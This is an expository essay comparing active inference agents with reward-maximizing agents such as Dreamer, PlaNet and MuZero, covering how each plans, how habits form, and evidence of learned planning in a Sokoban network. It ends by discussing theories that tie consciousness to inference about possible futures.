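The standard active inference agent refines its beliefs about states over many rounds, but it does not choose a policy iteratively. Once it has the scores, the softmax gives the probabilities of the policies in a single calculation. The rat in the T-maze scores each policy on a short list once and compares the scores, rather than starting with a rough plan and improving it. Researchers often describe active inference agents as iterative, in contrast to agents with amortized policy networks, but for the standard agent this is true only of perception.

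"Decision-time planning" is therefore the better description. PlaNet's repeated search is iterative in a way that scoring a list is not. Since PlaNet estimates the state in a single pass, the two agents are close to opposites: PlaNet iterates over actions and the standard active inference agent iterates over states. (The two processes do touch, since the agent's repeatedly refined beliefs feed into the scores.)

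### Planning for what one will learn

A fixed sequence of actions cannot adapt to what the agent learns while carrying it out. "Read the sign, then go left" commits the rat to going left whatever the sign shows. The policy's score therefore includes the value of the information but not the benefit the rat could get by using it.

Sophisticated inference, which Friston and colleagues introduced in 2020, removes the commitment. The agent considers an action, then each observation that might follow, then how it would update its beliefs, then what it would do next given those beliefs, and so on. In their words, it asks "what would I believe about what would happen if I did that". The score becomes recursive:

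$$G(a\mid b) = g(a\mid b) + \mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\sum_{a'} Q(a'\mid b_o)\, G(a'\mid b_o)\Big]$$

Here $b$ is the agent's current belief, $b_o$ is the belief it would have after observing $o$, and $g$ is the expected free energy of the next step alone. The calculation forms a tree that branches alternately over actions and observations.

Suppose the rat in the T-maze makes two moves and must stay in an upper arm once it enters one. Scored as fixed sequences, "sign, then left" gets 1.561 + 1.886 = 3.447, because the second move is still scored as a 50/50 guess. "Left, then stay" gets 3.772, so going to the sign first is better by 0.325 nats, as before. The recursive calculation instead uses the score of the best move after each possible sign, which is 0.654, for a total of 2.215. Going left first scores 3.993 under this calculation, so going to the sign first is better by 1.78 nats.

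Scoring fixed sequences also counts the same information twice. "Sign, then sign again" would score 3.121, better than both other sequences, although the rat would learn nothing from the second look. This does little harm if the agent replans after every step. Nuijten and de Vries report a similar flaw in their own planner, which credits a region once for every step the agent spends there.

Sophisticated inference and the standard method may perform equally well in a simple maze. In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) tested both in a T-maze without random events, and both read the cue and found the reward in all 200 episodes. They then built a maze in which reading a cue sent the agent to a random location, so the right next move depended on where it landed. The agent could also settle for a safe reward of 0.33 instead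 of trying for 1. The sophisticated agent read the cue every time and reached the goal in 94 percent of episodes. The standard agent read it in only 66 percent and reached the goal in 61 percent. It undervalued the cue because its fixed plans could not depend on where it landed.

Cooper and Velasquez also cite a proof by Da Costa and colleagues that the recursive scheme finds optimal policies for any finite horizon, whereas the standard scheme does so only when planning a single step. A tree of this kind also represents many alternative futures several steps ahead, a property that some theories tie to consciousness.

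### What it costs to look ahead

The list of fixed sequences grows exponentially with the horizon, and so does the memory required, because the standard agent stores a belief for every policy and time step. *Branching Time Active Inference* (Champion, Bowman and Grześ, 2021) gives a formula for this memory. By that formula, an agent with four actions, five states and a horizon of ten would have to store about 52 million numbers.

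The tree grows even faster in sophisticated inference, because it also branches over observations. If each of the four actions could lead to two observations, ten steps would produce over a billion paths. When planning involves a second agent, as in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025), the tree has to alternate between both agents' actions and observations.

Friston and colleagues prune the tree by having their program stop following a branch when an action or an observation becomes too unlikely, for example when its probability falls below 1/16. This can discard a path that starts badly but leads somewhere good. Champion and colleagues instead grow the tree from the present, adding branches where the scores so far are best or where the agent has explored least. They stop after a set number of expansions $K$, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to $K$. They suggest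 that this saving has a drawback, because an agent with the full list represents more of the paths it did not take, which might help it reason about what would have happened otherwise.

Paul, Sajid and colleagues (2023), in *On Efficient Computation in Active Inference*, describe a program that scores the last action first, then uses the result to score the one before it, and so on back to the present. Reusing each result, instead of recalculating it for every path that passes through the same state, reduces the computation by orders of magnitude. Paul, Isomura and Razi (2024), in *On Predictive Planning and Counterfactual Learning in Active Inference*, tested this method in a maze with 900 states, where the shortest route took 47 steps and random wandering took about 9,000. The planner learned to find its way within ten episodes. An agent that learned a direct mapping from states to actions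 needed more experience but no computation for planning, and it did better at balancing a pole on a cart.

In those tests, the agents could observe their state directly. When an agent can't, working backward is harder, because the value of an observation depends on what the agent already knows. Nuijten and de Vries say that the usual method, which assigns one value to each state, therefore does not apply to expected free energy.

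Changing how the program represents the future can also make planning more efficient. For a T-maze with five locations, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries stored a joint distribution over everything that might happen in four steps, which took 180,256 numbers. Splitting the distribution into one piece per time step makes its size grow only in proportion to the number of steps. This let them plan 20 steps ahead in a larger grid, where the agent had to find a key and open a door. The agent succeeded in 89 percent of episodes, but so did a version without the terms for information, since the agent came across the key and door as it moved around. Murphy notes that another option is to amortize the choice by training a policy network.

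### Is this ordinary variational inference?

Perception minimizes variational free energy, which includes a penalty for moving beliefs away from where they started. Planning instead minimizes expected free energy, which is lower, other things being equal, for policies that are likely to change beliefs. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley showed in 2021 that extending variational free energy into the future does not by itself make an agent explore.

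Nuijten and colleagues reconnected the two by adding factors called epistemic priors to the generative model. Minimizing the variational free energy of this enlarged model also minimizes the expected free energy of the plans, along with a penalty for complexity. They present this as evidence that planning and perception follow one principle. But the priors are odd, because they depend on the beliefs that the agent is calculating and because the researchers constructed them so that the result would include expected free energy.

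Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, make the additions explicit. Writing $\theta$ for unknown facts about the environment, they show that the full objective is

$$F + \underbrace{\sum_t \mathbf{H}[q(a_t\mid s_{t-1})]}_{\text{planning correction}} + \underbrace{\sum_t \Big(2\,\mathbf{H}[q(o_t\mid s_t,\theta)] - \mathbf{H}[q(s_t\mid s_{t-1},a_t)] - \mathbf{H}[q(o_t\mid s_t)]\Big)}_{\text{information correction}}$$

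where $F$ is the variational free energy of a model that includes the agent's preferences. Minimizing $F$ alone gives an overoptimistic agent, like Murphy's lottery player, whose plans assume good luck. Adding the planning correction removes the optimism and yields an agent that maximizes expected reward. Only with the information correction as well does the agent minimize expected free energy. So the answer is no, if "ordinary" means minimizing $F$ and nothing else. Active inference uses the methods of variational inference on a modified objective, and the modification is what makes the agent seek information.

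The researchers tested the corrections in three small grid worlds. In one, the agent could check rocks from a distance before deciding whether to sample them. With every correction, it collected 98.7 percent of the good rocks and earned an average reward of 4.01. All the other versions walked straight to the exit for a reward of 1. In a world with hidden pits and a monster, the full version succeeded in 40.7 percent of episodes, compared with 24 percent for the best alternative. The corrections partly counteract one another, so the usual guarantees of convergence do not apply, and the researchers had to adjust a damping setting by hand for each world.

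These newer agents choose their actions iteratively. The agent in the rock world passes messages back and forth along its imagined future, typically for up to 150 rounds, until its beliefs about actions stop changing. Nuijten and de Vries's agent learns its own world model and has no policy network or critic. At every time step, it improves its plan by ten steps of gradient descent on expected free energy. It does this from what remains of the previous plan and also from a fresh one, in case the old plan has become stuck, and keeps the better result.

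In its tenth episode of trying to swing a pendulum upright, this agent kept the pendulum up 75 percent of the time. The best competing method, a planner with a tuned bonus for exploration, kept it up 27 percent of the time. Without the terms for information, the agent never got the pendulum up in that episode. The goal lay beyond its planning horizon, so every plan it could simulate looked equally good and it stayed near the start. The agent estimates its current state with a single pass through a trained network, so its perception is amortized and its planning is iterative, the reverse of the standard agent.

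## Do real agents fall neatly into one kind or the other?

Dreamer maximizes reward and acts through a trained network, while the standard active inference agent minimizes expected free energy and plans whenever it has to choose. These two differences don't have to go together, and many agents both react and plan.

### Either goal works with either method

*On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) formally compares the two frameworks. Control as inference originally learned a mapping from states to actions and assumed that the agent can observe the true state. Active inference originally inferred fixed sequences of actions and assumed that the agent must work out the state from its observations. The frameworks also represent goals differently. By rewriting each framework in the other's terms, the researchers showed that only this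 difference is fundamental.

To give active inference a policy network $q_\phi$, they included actions in the expected free energy. The network then learns to minimize, at each time step,

$$-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\log \tilde p(o_t)\big]}_{\text{preferred outcomes}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(s_t\mid o_t)\,\|\,q(s_t)\big)\big]}_{\text{information gain}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(a_t\mid s_t)\,\|\,p(a_t\mid s_t)\big)\big]}_{\text{departure from prior actions}}$$

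The first two terms make up the expected free energy of the standard agent. The third, which also appears in control as inference, measures how far the network's choices depart from the actions the agent considered likely beforehand. The conversion also works in the other direction. A control-as-inference agent can compute a total score for each fixed sequence of actions and turn the scores into probabilities with a softmax, as the rat in the T-maze does.

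Control as inference still keeps the goal separate from its model of the world, while active inference builds the goal into the model. As a result, an active inference agent scores better when it expects its beliefs about the state to change, so it seeks out information. A control-as-inference agent doesn't seek out information, because it is penalized when its beliefs about the state depart from its predictions.

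We can't tell from an agent's objective whether it simulates futures when it acts. For example, an agent could learn during training to seek information and then do so by reflex.

### Active inference agents that form habits

In 2016, Friston and colleagues built such an agent, a simulated rat that chose among ten fixed sequences of moves and one habit. The habit is a policy in the reinforcement learning sense, because it specifies where to go next from each state, regardless of time or context.

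At first the habit is empty, and the rat plans. The program builds the habit from this planned behavior by counting, after each trial, the transitions between states and the policy the rat probably used. If the behavior becomes regular, the habit explains it more simply than any fixed sequence does, and the habit's probability rises until the rat follows it routinely.

Psychologists test for habits by making a reward less attractive and checking whether an animal keeps working for it. Friston and colleagues simulated this test by changing the agent's preferences so that a neutral outcome became the best one. When they made this change after 16 trials, the agent changed its behavior immediately, before it had sampled the devalued reward. When they waited until trial 48, the agent had formed its habit and carried on as before, and each repetition strengthened the habit.

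In another simulation, the food changed sides at random between trials, so the rat always needed to read the sign. It planned the detour to the sign for about 16 trials, and after that it went to the sign and then to the correct arm out of habit. An observer who saw only the later trials might mistake this habit for deliberate information-seeking.

Friston and colleagues concluded that the distinction between "belief-free" and "belief-based" behavior is more important than the one between model-free and model-based. Behavior is belief-free if the current state alone determines the action, and belief-based if the action depends on what the agent knows or is unsure of. In their example, a belief-free owl hunting a mouse flies straight at it, which works only if the owl knows where the mouse is. A belief-based owl that isn't sure where the mouse is flies to a vantage point first.

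This distinction is useful, but it doesn't match the one between reacting and planning. A trained network could take the agent's uncertainty as an input and learn to output "fly to the vantage point" whenever uncertainty is high, which would make its behavior both belief-based and amortized.

### Storing the results of planning

A simpler way to form habits is to save the results of planning and reuse them. Maisto, Friston and Pezzulo (2019), in *Caching mechanisms for habit formation in Active Inference*, tested this in a double T-maze, where a simulated rat makes four moves to reach one of four possible reward sites. It chooses among 17 sequences of moves. The reward appeared at the same site in 95 percent of trials until after trial 20, when the researchers moved it.

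Whenever the rat plans, it stores the probability of each sequence for each state. Each new result moves the stored value part of the way toward it, and further if the rat is more certain which state it is in. Suppose the stored probability of a sequence is 50 percent, planning now gives 95 percent, and the value moves 80 percent of the way. It rises to 86 percent, and another trial with the same result brings it to 93 percent. Once a stored probability exceeds 90 percent, the rat can follow that sequence without finishing its calculations.

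Maisto and colleagues compared three versions of the agent, which check the stored values at different points.

| When the agent checks its stored values | What it does first | Mean time per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Before planning | nothing, since it relies on the context it inferred in the previous trial | 5.4 ms |
| During the first step of planning | estimates its state and predicts one step ahead | 6.0 ms |
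| While scoring the sequences | simulates until it reaches a state with a good stored sequence | 8.3 ms |

The agent that checked before planning began to act from habit around trial 5. When the reward moved, it kept going to the old site for a few trials. The missing reward increased its uncertainty about the context, so no stored value passed the threshold and it went back to planning. By about trial 30 it had a new habit. It kept much of what it had stored about the old context, so it could have reused the old habit if the reward had moved back.

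The other two agents could both plan and act from habit within a single trial. For the agent that looked one step ahead, the last move became habitual first, then some of the earlier ones, so it started a run through the maze by planning and finished it by habit. Calling a whole agent, or even a whole trial, habitual or deliberate can therefore be too coarse.

Caching has drawbacks. Maisto and colleagues compare the agent that checks before planning to someone who has been told that the coffee machine is broken but tries to use it anyway. Agents with stored values also explore too little, because those values don't change when new information becomes worth seeking. The method works only if the agent already knows how its actions change the state, its preferences stay fixed, it visits each state just once, and one of its listed sequences is suitable as a habit.

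A cache is a very basic form of amortization. It is a lookup table, so it has no entry for a state the agent hasn't met. Larger active inference agents use a neural network, which can generalize to new states.

### Active inference with neural networks

In *Deep active inference agents using Monte-Carlo methods*, Fountas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) combined a planner with what they called a habitual network. A trained encoder estimates the agent's current state from images in one pass. The agent then builds a tree of possible futures through repeated simulation. Each simulation follows one path from the present, calculates the expected free energy of any new part of it, and updates the scores of the earlier steps.

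The habitual network is a policy network that guides which action the search tries when it reaches a new state. Its influence on a given action shrinks each time the planner tries that action, so the agent relies more on its own simulations as they accumulate. The search ends when one action has a clear lead or after a maximum number of rounds, so the agent plans for longer when the choice is hard. With four actions, for example, a threshold of 0.1 ends the search once one action accounts for more than 35 percent of the tries.

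The habitual network in turn learns to reproduce the actions the planner chose. Agreement between the two also affects what the agent learns about its surroundings. While they disagree, the program treats the agent's predictions about the next state as imprecise, and it gives those predictions more weight as the habit comes to match the plan.

Fountas and colleagues tested the agent on a shape-sorting task and in a three-dimensional arena where it approached green objects and avoided red ones. In the arena, it performed best with at most 16 rounds of search and a threshold of about 0.1. It could still plan when the researchers briefly cut off its vision, though it did worse the longer it went without sight. In the sorting task, the active inference agents explored more than an agent that only maximized reward, but collected about as much reward. The researchers say it isn't clear that expected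 free energy helps when reward is all that matters.

Taheri Yeganeh, Jafari and Matta (2025), in *Deep Active Inference Agents for Delayed and Long-Horizon Environments*, describe an earlier agent of theirs that mixed the two kinds of control more directly. It averaged the output of a trained network with the result of planning:

$$P(a) = w\,Q_\phi(a) + (1-w)\,P_{\text{plan}}(a)$$

Here $Q_\phi$ comes from a network trained on long-term outcomes, $P_{\text{plan}}$ comes from expected free energy over a short horizon, and $w$ sets the balance. If the network gives an action a probability of 90 percent, the planner gives it 30 percent, and $w$ is one half, the agent takes that action 60 percent of the time. When it does, there is no fact about which of the two processes made the choice.

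Their 2025 agent does nearly all of its planning during training. It switches machines on and off in a simulated car factory to save energy without losing much production. The effects of these decisions show up only over about eight hours, during which the agent may take thousands of actions, so a planner that looks a few steps ahead gets mostly noise.

The agent's world model takes a description of the actor as one of its inputs and directly predicts the state that this actor would bring about 300 steps later. The program calculates the expected free energy of that state and how small changes to the actor's weights would lower it, then adjusts the weights accordingly. This is background planning much like Dreamer's, except that the agent minimizes expected free energy and the simulation skips the steps in between.

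When the trained agent runs the factory, each action takes one pass through the actor. Once every 300 steps, the agent also uses its world model to adjust the actor for the period ahead. In a simulated month, it saved 12.5 percent of the energy that the factory would use with its machines always on, and lost 2.6 percent of production. DQN, a model-free agent from an earlier study, saved 10.9 percent and lost 4.8 percent at the setting that saved the most energy. Other DQN settings lost as little as 0.4 percent of production but saved only 2.5 percent of the energy. The results show that an active inference agent can perform well with almost no planning at the moment of action. DQN lacks a world model and also has a different objective, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of either.

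### Reward-maximizing agents that plan when they act

DeepMind's MuZero, a later reward-maximizing agent introduced in 2019, plans at decision time as PlaNet does. It searches a tree of possible moves. A policy network guides which moves the search tries, a learned model predicts the latent state that would follow each one, and a value network estimates how much reward would follow from that state. MuZero then chooses a move based on how often the search tried each one. In training, the policy network learns to match the results of the search, as Fountas and colleagues' habitual network does.

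As Zidan and colleagues explain, MuZero's model predicts only the quantities that matter for planning, and MuZero reached superhuman performance in several domains without being given the rules. An agent can therefore plan many moves ahead without being able to generate an image of any situation it considers.

TD-MPC2, from 2023, applies a similar combination to simulated robots. Much like PlaNet, it refines short sequences of actions over several rounds, but it takes some of its candidate sequences from a policy network. It also uses a value network to estimate the reward beyond the last simulated step, which addresses PlaNet's problem with distant rewards.

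More recent planners use models that learned from large collections of video. In 2025, Meta's V-JEPA 2 controlled robot arms by searching for actions whose predicted result came closest to a picture of the goal. Zidan and colleagues describe it, along with NVIDIA's Cosmos and DeepMind's Genie, as part of a move toward general simulators that learn from large amounts of data before being adapted to a task. They also describe FutureX, a driving system that reacts in ordinary traffic and runs its world model to look ahead only when the scene is complex enough to need it.

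### When the actor proposes and the planner refines

Tschantz and colleagues called their combination control as hybrid inference. At each step, a policy network gives a first guess and a planner improves it. The planner needs a whole sequence of actions, but the network outputs only one action for each state. So the agent has to simulate the future even to produce the first guess. The network picks an action, the agent's learned model predicts the next state, and this repeats for seven steps.

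The result is a bell curve over action sequences, which is narrower where the network is more confident. The planner refines this curve over several rounds of 500 simulated sequences, much as PlaNet does, but it also favors sequences that the current curve makes probable. A wide initial curve therefore has little effect on the outcome, but a narrow one is hard for the planner to change.

A planner considers many bad actions but carries out only good ones, so a network trained on the agent's actual behavior would rarely learn what makes an action bad. The researchers instead trained their network on all the futures the planner had simulated, and found this to be crucial. The same simulations helped choose the current action and trained the network for later ones, combining decision-time planning with background planning.

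Tschantz and colleagues examined how the balance shifted during learning by having the agent steer a point from one corner of a square to the opposite corner, through a small gap in a wall. Early on, the network's guesses were highly uncertain and the planner found the route. As the network improved, the planner changed its guesses less, and by the end of training it hardly changed them at all.

Tschantz and colleagues describe this as a gradual change from a model-based to a model-free agent. That description fits the agent's choices, but not the computation behind them. The planner still runs at every step and simulates hundreds of futures, even though the agent would act in nearly the same way without them. The researchers suggest reducing this computation by stopping the planner once the network is confident enough. An agent with that rule would behave almost identically but simulate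 far less. If looking ahead matters to consciousness, theorists have to specify whether the simulations must affect what the agent does or only take place.

The researchers also tested the agent on Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. It learned faster and ended up performing better than either a model-free agent or a planner working alone. However, they point out that their planner scored lower than planners in earlier studies, probably because they gave it fewer parameters. The result shows that a policy network can help a small planner, but not that the combination beats the best planners. (A related scheme, hybrid predictive coding, refines a network's first guess about what the agent perceives.)

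### Planning inside a trained network

In all of these agents, the designers decided where planning would happen, but a network can also learn to plan without a built-in planner. The best evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the level impossible to solve.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network to play Sokoban by trial and error, without giving it a model of the game or a search procedure. The network is recurrent, meaning it passes its internal activations from one time step to the next. It runs its three layers three times for each move, and its activations are arranged in a grid like the squares of the game.

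After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99 percent of levels it had never seen. An agent with a built-in procedure for imagining the future solved 84 percent. Although every training level had four boxes, the network's success rate fell by only 3.5 percentage points on levels with seven.

The researchers then tested whether extra time improved the network's performance. They made it wait for up to ten steps at the start of a level, during which it received the same picture and its actions had no effect. On medium-difficulty levels, this raised its success rate by about 5 percent. A simpler recurrent network gained nothing from waiting. A network that had memorized an answer for each position would gain nothing either, so this one was probably still computing its answer during the wait.

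On the hardest levels, a conventional planner still did better, given enough time. A larger version of the network solved 80 percent of them in less than 48 minutes. The planner, a tree search guided by a small network, solved 94 percent but took 10 hours.

Guez and colleagues defined planning by what an agent can do, so they didn't look for plans inside the network. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) looked for them in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, and found a representation of the network's future actions that predicted them about 50 steps ahead. This representation causally affected the network's moves. The plan became longer and better over the first few steps of a level.

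At the start of a level, the network also sometimes moved in circles before touching a box, which gave it the extra time that Guez and colleagues had given their network. Taufeeque and colleagues showed that training encourages this pacing because it allows more computation before a move that can't be undone.

Bush and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They trained probes, which are simple classifiers used to detect particular information in a network's activations. For each square of the board, the probes could predict the direction from which the agent would next enter the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The researchers then edited the activations to represent a different route, and the agent often followed the new one.

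Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Some sets of activations each stand for one direction. If the activation for "right" is high at a square, a box that reaches that square will be pushed right. The connections between these sets encode how each push changes a box's position, so the network has learned part of a transition model. The network uses these connections to extend paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, while negative values mark the obstacles.

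The network fits both definitions. It is amortized because a trained function turns observations into actions without a separate search procedure. It also does iterative inference because it improves a plan for the current level over several steps, then starts again on the next level. Guez and colleagues trained their network with a model-free method, but a network trained this way can end up containing a partial model.

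The lack of a dedicated place for a plan in Dreamer's design doesn't rule out hidden planning of this kind, since the Sokoban network's design has none either. But Dreamer has less room for such planning, because training the actor doesn't change the recurrent part of the world model. Training on reward therefore can't shape that part to hold plans for the actor the way it shaped the Sokoban network. Any lookahead that the actor learned for itself would have to fit into a single pass. That makes a 50-step plan unlikely, but ruling out a shorter one would require examining a trained Dreamer's activations.

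Language models that reason in text before answering are another mixed case. Each pass through the trained network produces a small piece of text, which becomes part of the input for the next pass. The model can propose an answer, find a problem with it and try another without changing its weights. This computation happens at the moment of choice, and it counts as decision-time planning when the model uses the text to work out what different actions would lead to and the final answer depends on that text. Zidan and colleagues note that writing out every step takes a lot of computation. They describe systems such as Coconut, which reasons in the network's internal activations instead and can consider several continuations at once. Its reasoning would be harder for an observer to follow, as it is in the Sokoban network.

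### Where each agent does its computing

The table below separates what each agent works out in training or earlier trials from what it works out when it has to act.

| Agent | Goal | Computed beforehand | Computed at the moment of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | reward | world model; actor and critic trained on imagined trajectories | state estimate and one pass through the actor |
| PlaNet | reward | world model | state estimate and repeated search over action sequences |
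| MuZero | reward | model, policy and value networks | tree search guided by the networks |
| TD-MPC2 | reward | model, policy and value networks | repeated search, with some candidates from the policy network |
| Control as hybrid inference | reward | model; actor trained on the planner's simulations | the actor's proposal, then repeated refinement |
| Sokoban network | reward | one recurrent network, with no model or planner supplied | a plan that develops in its activations over several steps |
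| Standard active inference agent | expected free energy | generative model, given or learned | repeated state estimation, then one score per action sequence |
| Active inference with cached habits | expected free energy | stored probabilities from earlier planning | a stored sequence if one passes the threshold, otherwise planning |
| Active inference with a habitual network | expected free energy | model; habitual network trained on the planner's choices | tree search until one action has a clear lead or the rounds run out |
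| Factory agent (2025) | expected free energy | model; actor trained on predictions 300 steps ahead | one pass through the actor, which the agent adjusts every 300 steps |

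## Does consciousness consist in weighing possible futures?

Friston (2018), in *Am I Self-Conscious?*, proposed that consciousness consists in working out what one's own possible actions would lead to, and is "nothing more than inference about *my* future". If he is right, whether an agent plans, like the standard active inference agent, or reacts, like Dreamer, matters a great deal to whether it is conscious. But his argument leaves open whether a conscious system has to be looking ahead at that moment or only has to be able to, and whether agents that form habits count as conscious depends on the answer.

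### From staying alive to looking ahead

Friston starts from the fact that living things keep returning to a limited set of states. A person wakes up, drinks coffee and goes to work day after day, and her body temperature stays within a narrow range. Even a drop of oil in water has characteristic states in this sense, because its diameter stays about the same, whereas a drop of ink disperses.

He then describes this persistence as inference. Let $p(o)$ be how often a system is in condition $o$. The surprise of that condition is $-\ln p(o)$, which is large for rare conditions. High surprise in this sense doesn't imply that the system feels anything. Statisticians use the same quantity to measure how badly a model predicts some data. A system that stays in its usual conditions therefore behaves as though it were collecting evidence for a model in which it continues to exist.

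This makes inference too common to distinguish conscious systems from others. The equation for how traits spread through a population is formally equivalent to one that engineers use to filter noisy signals, so natural selection counts as inference too. Friston doubts that evolution is conscious and looks for something that people have and evolution lacks.

His answer is a model that extends into the future, which a system needs in order to infer what its actions will cause. The model's temporal depth, or "thickness", is how far ahead it extends. Its counterfactual depth is the number of alternative futures it represents, which tends to grow quickly with temporal depth, as in the branching trees of sophisticated inference. The system can do only one thing at a time, so it has to select an action.

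Friston argues that it will select the action with the lowest expected surprise. The two quantities to compare are

$$\text{surprise now: } -\ln p(o) \qquad\qquad \text{expected surprise of action } a\text{: } \mathbb{E}_{Q(o\mid a)}\big[-\ln p(o)\big]$$

Suppose an animal is warm 95 percent of the time and cold 5 percent of the time. Being warm has a surprise of 0.05 nats, and being cold has a surprise of 3.00. A shivering reflex starts only when the animal is already cold. An animal with a model of the future can compare a night outside, with an even chance of getting cold, to a night in its burrow, where the chance is 10 percent. The expected surprise is 1.52 nats outside and 0.35 in the burrow, so it goes in while it is still warm. (Expected free energy also gives credit for information, as in the T-maze.)

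Friston concludes that it is plausible to call such systems conscious "because they have beliefs about what it is like to act". This is the weakest step in the argument, because beliefs in active inference are only probability distributions. The rat in the T-maze has beliefs about how likely food and shocks are if it goes left, but it doesn't follow that there is anything it is like for the rat to go left. Friston's phrase could refer to either the rat's predictions or its experience, and inferring the second from the first requires a reason.

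Friston does make a related point about the "hard problem", the question of why any physical process comes with experience at all. People often pose this problem by imagining a being just like themselves with no experience, and Friston points out that only a system capable of "what if" thinking could pose it. That seems right, but it concerns the ability to ask about experience, and a creature might feel pain without being able to wonder why it does.

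### Viruses, vegans and the place where selection happens

Friston illustrates the difference by comparing a virus with a vegan reading a menu. The virus fits his broad description of inference because it responds to its surroundings in ways that help it persist. Unlike the vegan, though, it has no model of what would happen if it acted differently.

He describes this as a difference in the "locus of selection". Viruses vary, and the ones that suit their surroundings leave more copies, so the selection takes place among competing viruses in the present. A person can select among imagined actions and drop a bad plan without suffering its results. Natural selection reduces surprise, in Friston's sense, but it doesn't compare how much surprise different courses of selection would lead to.

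The same contrast applies to ways of making artificial agents. An engineer could produce a good policy network by generating thousands of random ones, testing them all and copying the best with small changes. Selection would then occur among networks, as it does among viruses. Dreamer's training instead occurs inside one agent, which uses simulated futures to change its own actor.

### A survey of the present that serves planning

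Friston ties consciousness to a model of the future, while the neuroscientist Cyriel Pennartz ties it to a model of the present that helps with decisions about the future.

*Consciousness, Representation, Action* (2018) sets out the view that consciousness is specifically associated with deliberate, goal-directed behavior, although what people experience at a given moment need not depend on how they are interacting with their surroundings. *What is neurorepresentationalism?* (2022) develops this view into a theory of experience as a survey of one's body and surroundings. The survey combines several senses into a single scene, with the subject located inside it. The scene stays stable when the eyes move but changes when the surroundings change. The theory holds that planned behavior requires such a survey, while reflexes and habits don't.

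Pennartz, Farisco and Evers (2019), in *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, explain why a survey of its situation would be useful to an animal. An animal choosing a route to food has to consider the effort involved, the layout of the ground and the other animals nearby. Even an object of no value to it may be an obstacle. A habit is a response to one familiar stimulus, so the animal can carry it out without combining all this information.

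They claim that consciousness supports complex decisions, not that it consists in making them. Their claim therefore allows a system to be conscious when it is not deciding anything.

Pennartz and colleagues deny that planning proves consciousness. Behavior counts as goal-directed if it depends on a representation of an action's outcome and on knowledge that the action causes that outcome. Neither condition includes experience. They therefore treat goal-directed behavior as one of six indicators of consciousness, alongside others such as memory for particular events and susceptibility to illusions, and they put most weight on whether the indicators agree.

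Machines may not need a survey. Artificial processors can be far faster than neurons, so a robot might check the objects around it one at a time without ever building a unified scene. It might also rely on a solution that its programmers worked out. Pennartz and colleagues give the example of Asimo, a Honda robot that could kick a ball into a goal in a Tokyo museum but repeated the same movements at the next show. They prefer to watch a machine for a long time and see how it improvises when its surroundings change.

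### What active inference models of consciousness have in common

In *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (2024), Whyte, Corcoran and seven colleagues, including Friston, began by reviewing active inference models of particular phenomena, such as a visible object fading from awareness. They then asked what the models share.

In all of these models, a person's experience corresponds to the states she infers, whether of the world, her body or her own brain. Her experience can't change unless some inferred state changes, though she can revise her estimate of a state without noticing any difference.

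So the theory needs to specify which inferred states are conscious. Whyte and colleagues propose that a belief is conscious if it can inform a choice among policies, meaning candidate sequences of actions. To do this, the belief must change slowly enough to outlast momentary sensations and be precise enough to distinguish between the policies. For example, someone holding a wet glass adjusts her grip using rapid estimates of pressure that need not inform any choice, but her belief that the glass is slipping can inform a decision to put it down.

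They add that a belief doesn't have to be informing a choice to be conscious, as long as it has the capacity to inform one. They consider this condition necessary and sufficient in humans and in animals with similar brains, and take no position on systems very different from us.

Their main evidence is that, in the models they reviewed, the beliefs that best match people's experience are the ones that drive their reports. But reporting is itself an action, so any model of an experiment in which people say what they saw will contain beliefs that drive the choice of report. The feature these models share may therefore come from how researchers measure consciousness, and it fits conscious access better than it fits experience.

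### Having a deep model, or using it

Friston's essay supports two readings. He calls consciousness a process, like the weather, and identifies it with inference about the future, which suggests that a system is conscious only while it is looking ahead. But he also describes agents as systems that "have evolved thick generative models" and "can simulate multiple futures", which suggests that having the model is enough for consciousness.

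Sleep counts against the second reading, at least in its simplest form. Friston says that people lose consciousness when their models lose their thickness. But someone in dreamless sleep still has what she has learned about the world, since she can plan again as soon as she wakes. If storing a deep model were enough for consciousness, she would be conscious during dreamless sleep.

The condition proposed by Whyte and colleagues falls in between. While a person is awake, her current beliefs are ready to inform a choice even if she isn't making one, but in dreamless sleep they presumably aren't.

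Friston does not discuss artificial agents, so the table applies these three versions of the criterion to cases that neither he nor Whyte and colleagues assess.

| Case | Has a model of what its actions lead to | Could use it to choose its present action | Is using it to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer acting | yes | no, unless someone adds a planner | no |
| Dreamer training on imagined trajectories | yes | no | no, though it simulates futures |
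| Active inference agent planning | yes | yes | yes |
| The same agent following a cached habit | yes | yes | no |

Dreamer's world model could predict future states while the agent acts, since PlaNet plans with nearly the same kind of model. But Dreamer has no procedure for comparing possible futures before it acts, so it could plan only if someone reprogrammed it.

Dreamer's training is the hardest case. Its imagined trajectories give it temporal depth, but it imagines only one future from each starting state, so it has little counterfactual depth. Friston treats counterfactual depth as following from temporal depth, but Dreamer shows that a program can have temporal depth with very little counterfactual depth. Dreamer also uses its simulations to train the actor instead of to choose an action. If simulating one's own future were enough for consciousness, Dreamer would be a candidate only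 between episodes, when it isn't acting in its environment. A stricter reading would exclude Dreamer even then, because it pursues reward and gives no credit for reducing uncertainty.

The planning agent meets every version of the criterion, because it compares futures and selects among them within itself.

The three versions of the claim differ most clearly in the habit case. If consciousness requires looking ahead at the moment of action, the simulated rat that Maisto and colleagues built would have lost it when habit took over and regained it when the habit failed. A variant of the rat that started a run by planning and finished it by habit would have lost it partway through the maze. If the capacity to plan is enough, these switches between planning and habit would have made no difference to whether the rat was conscious.

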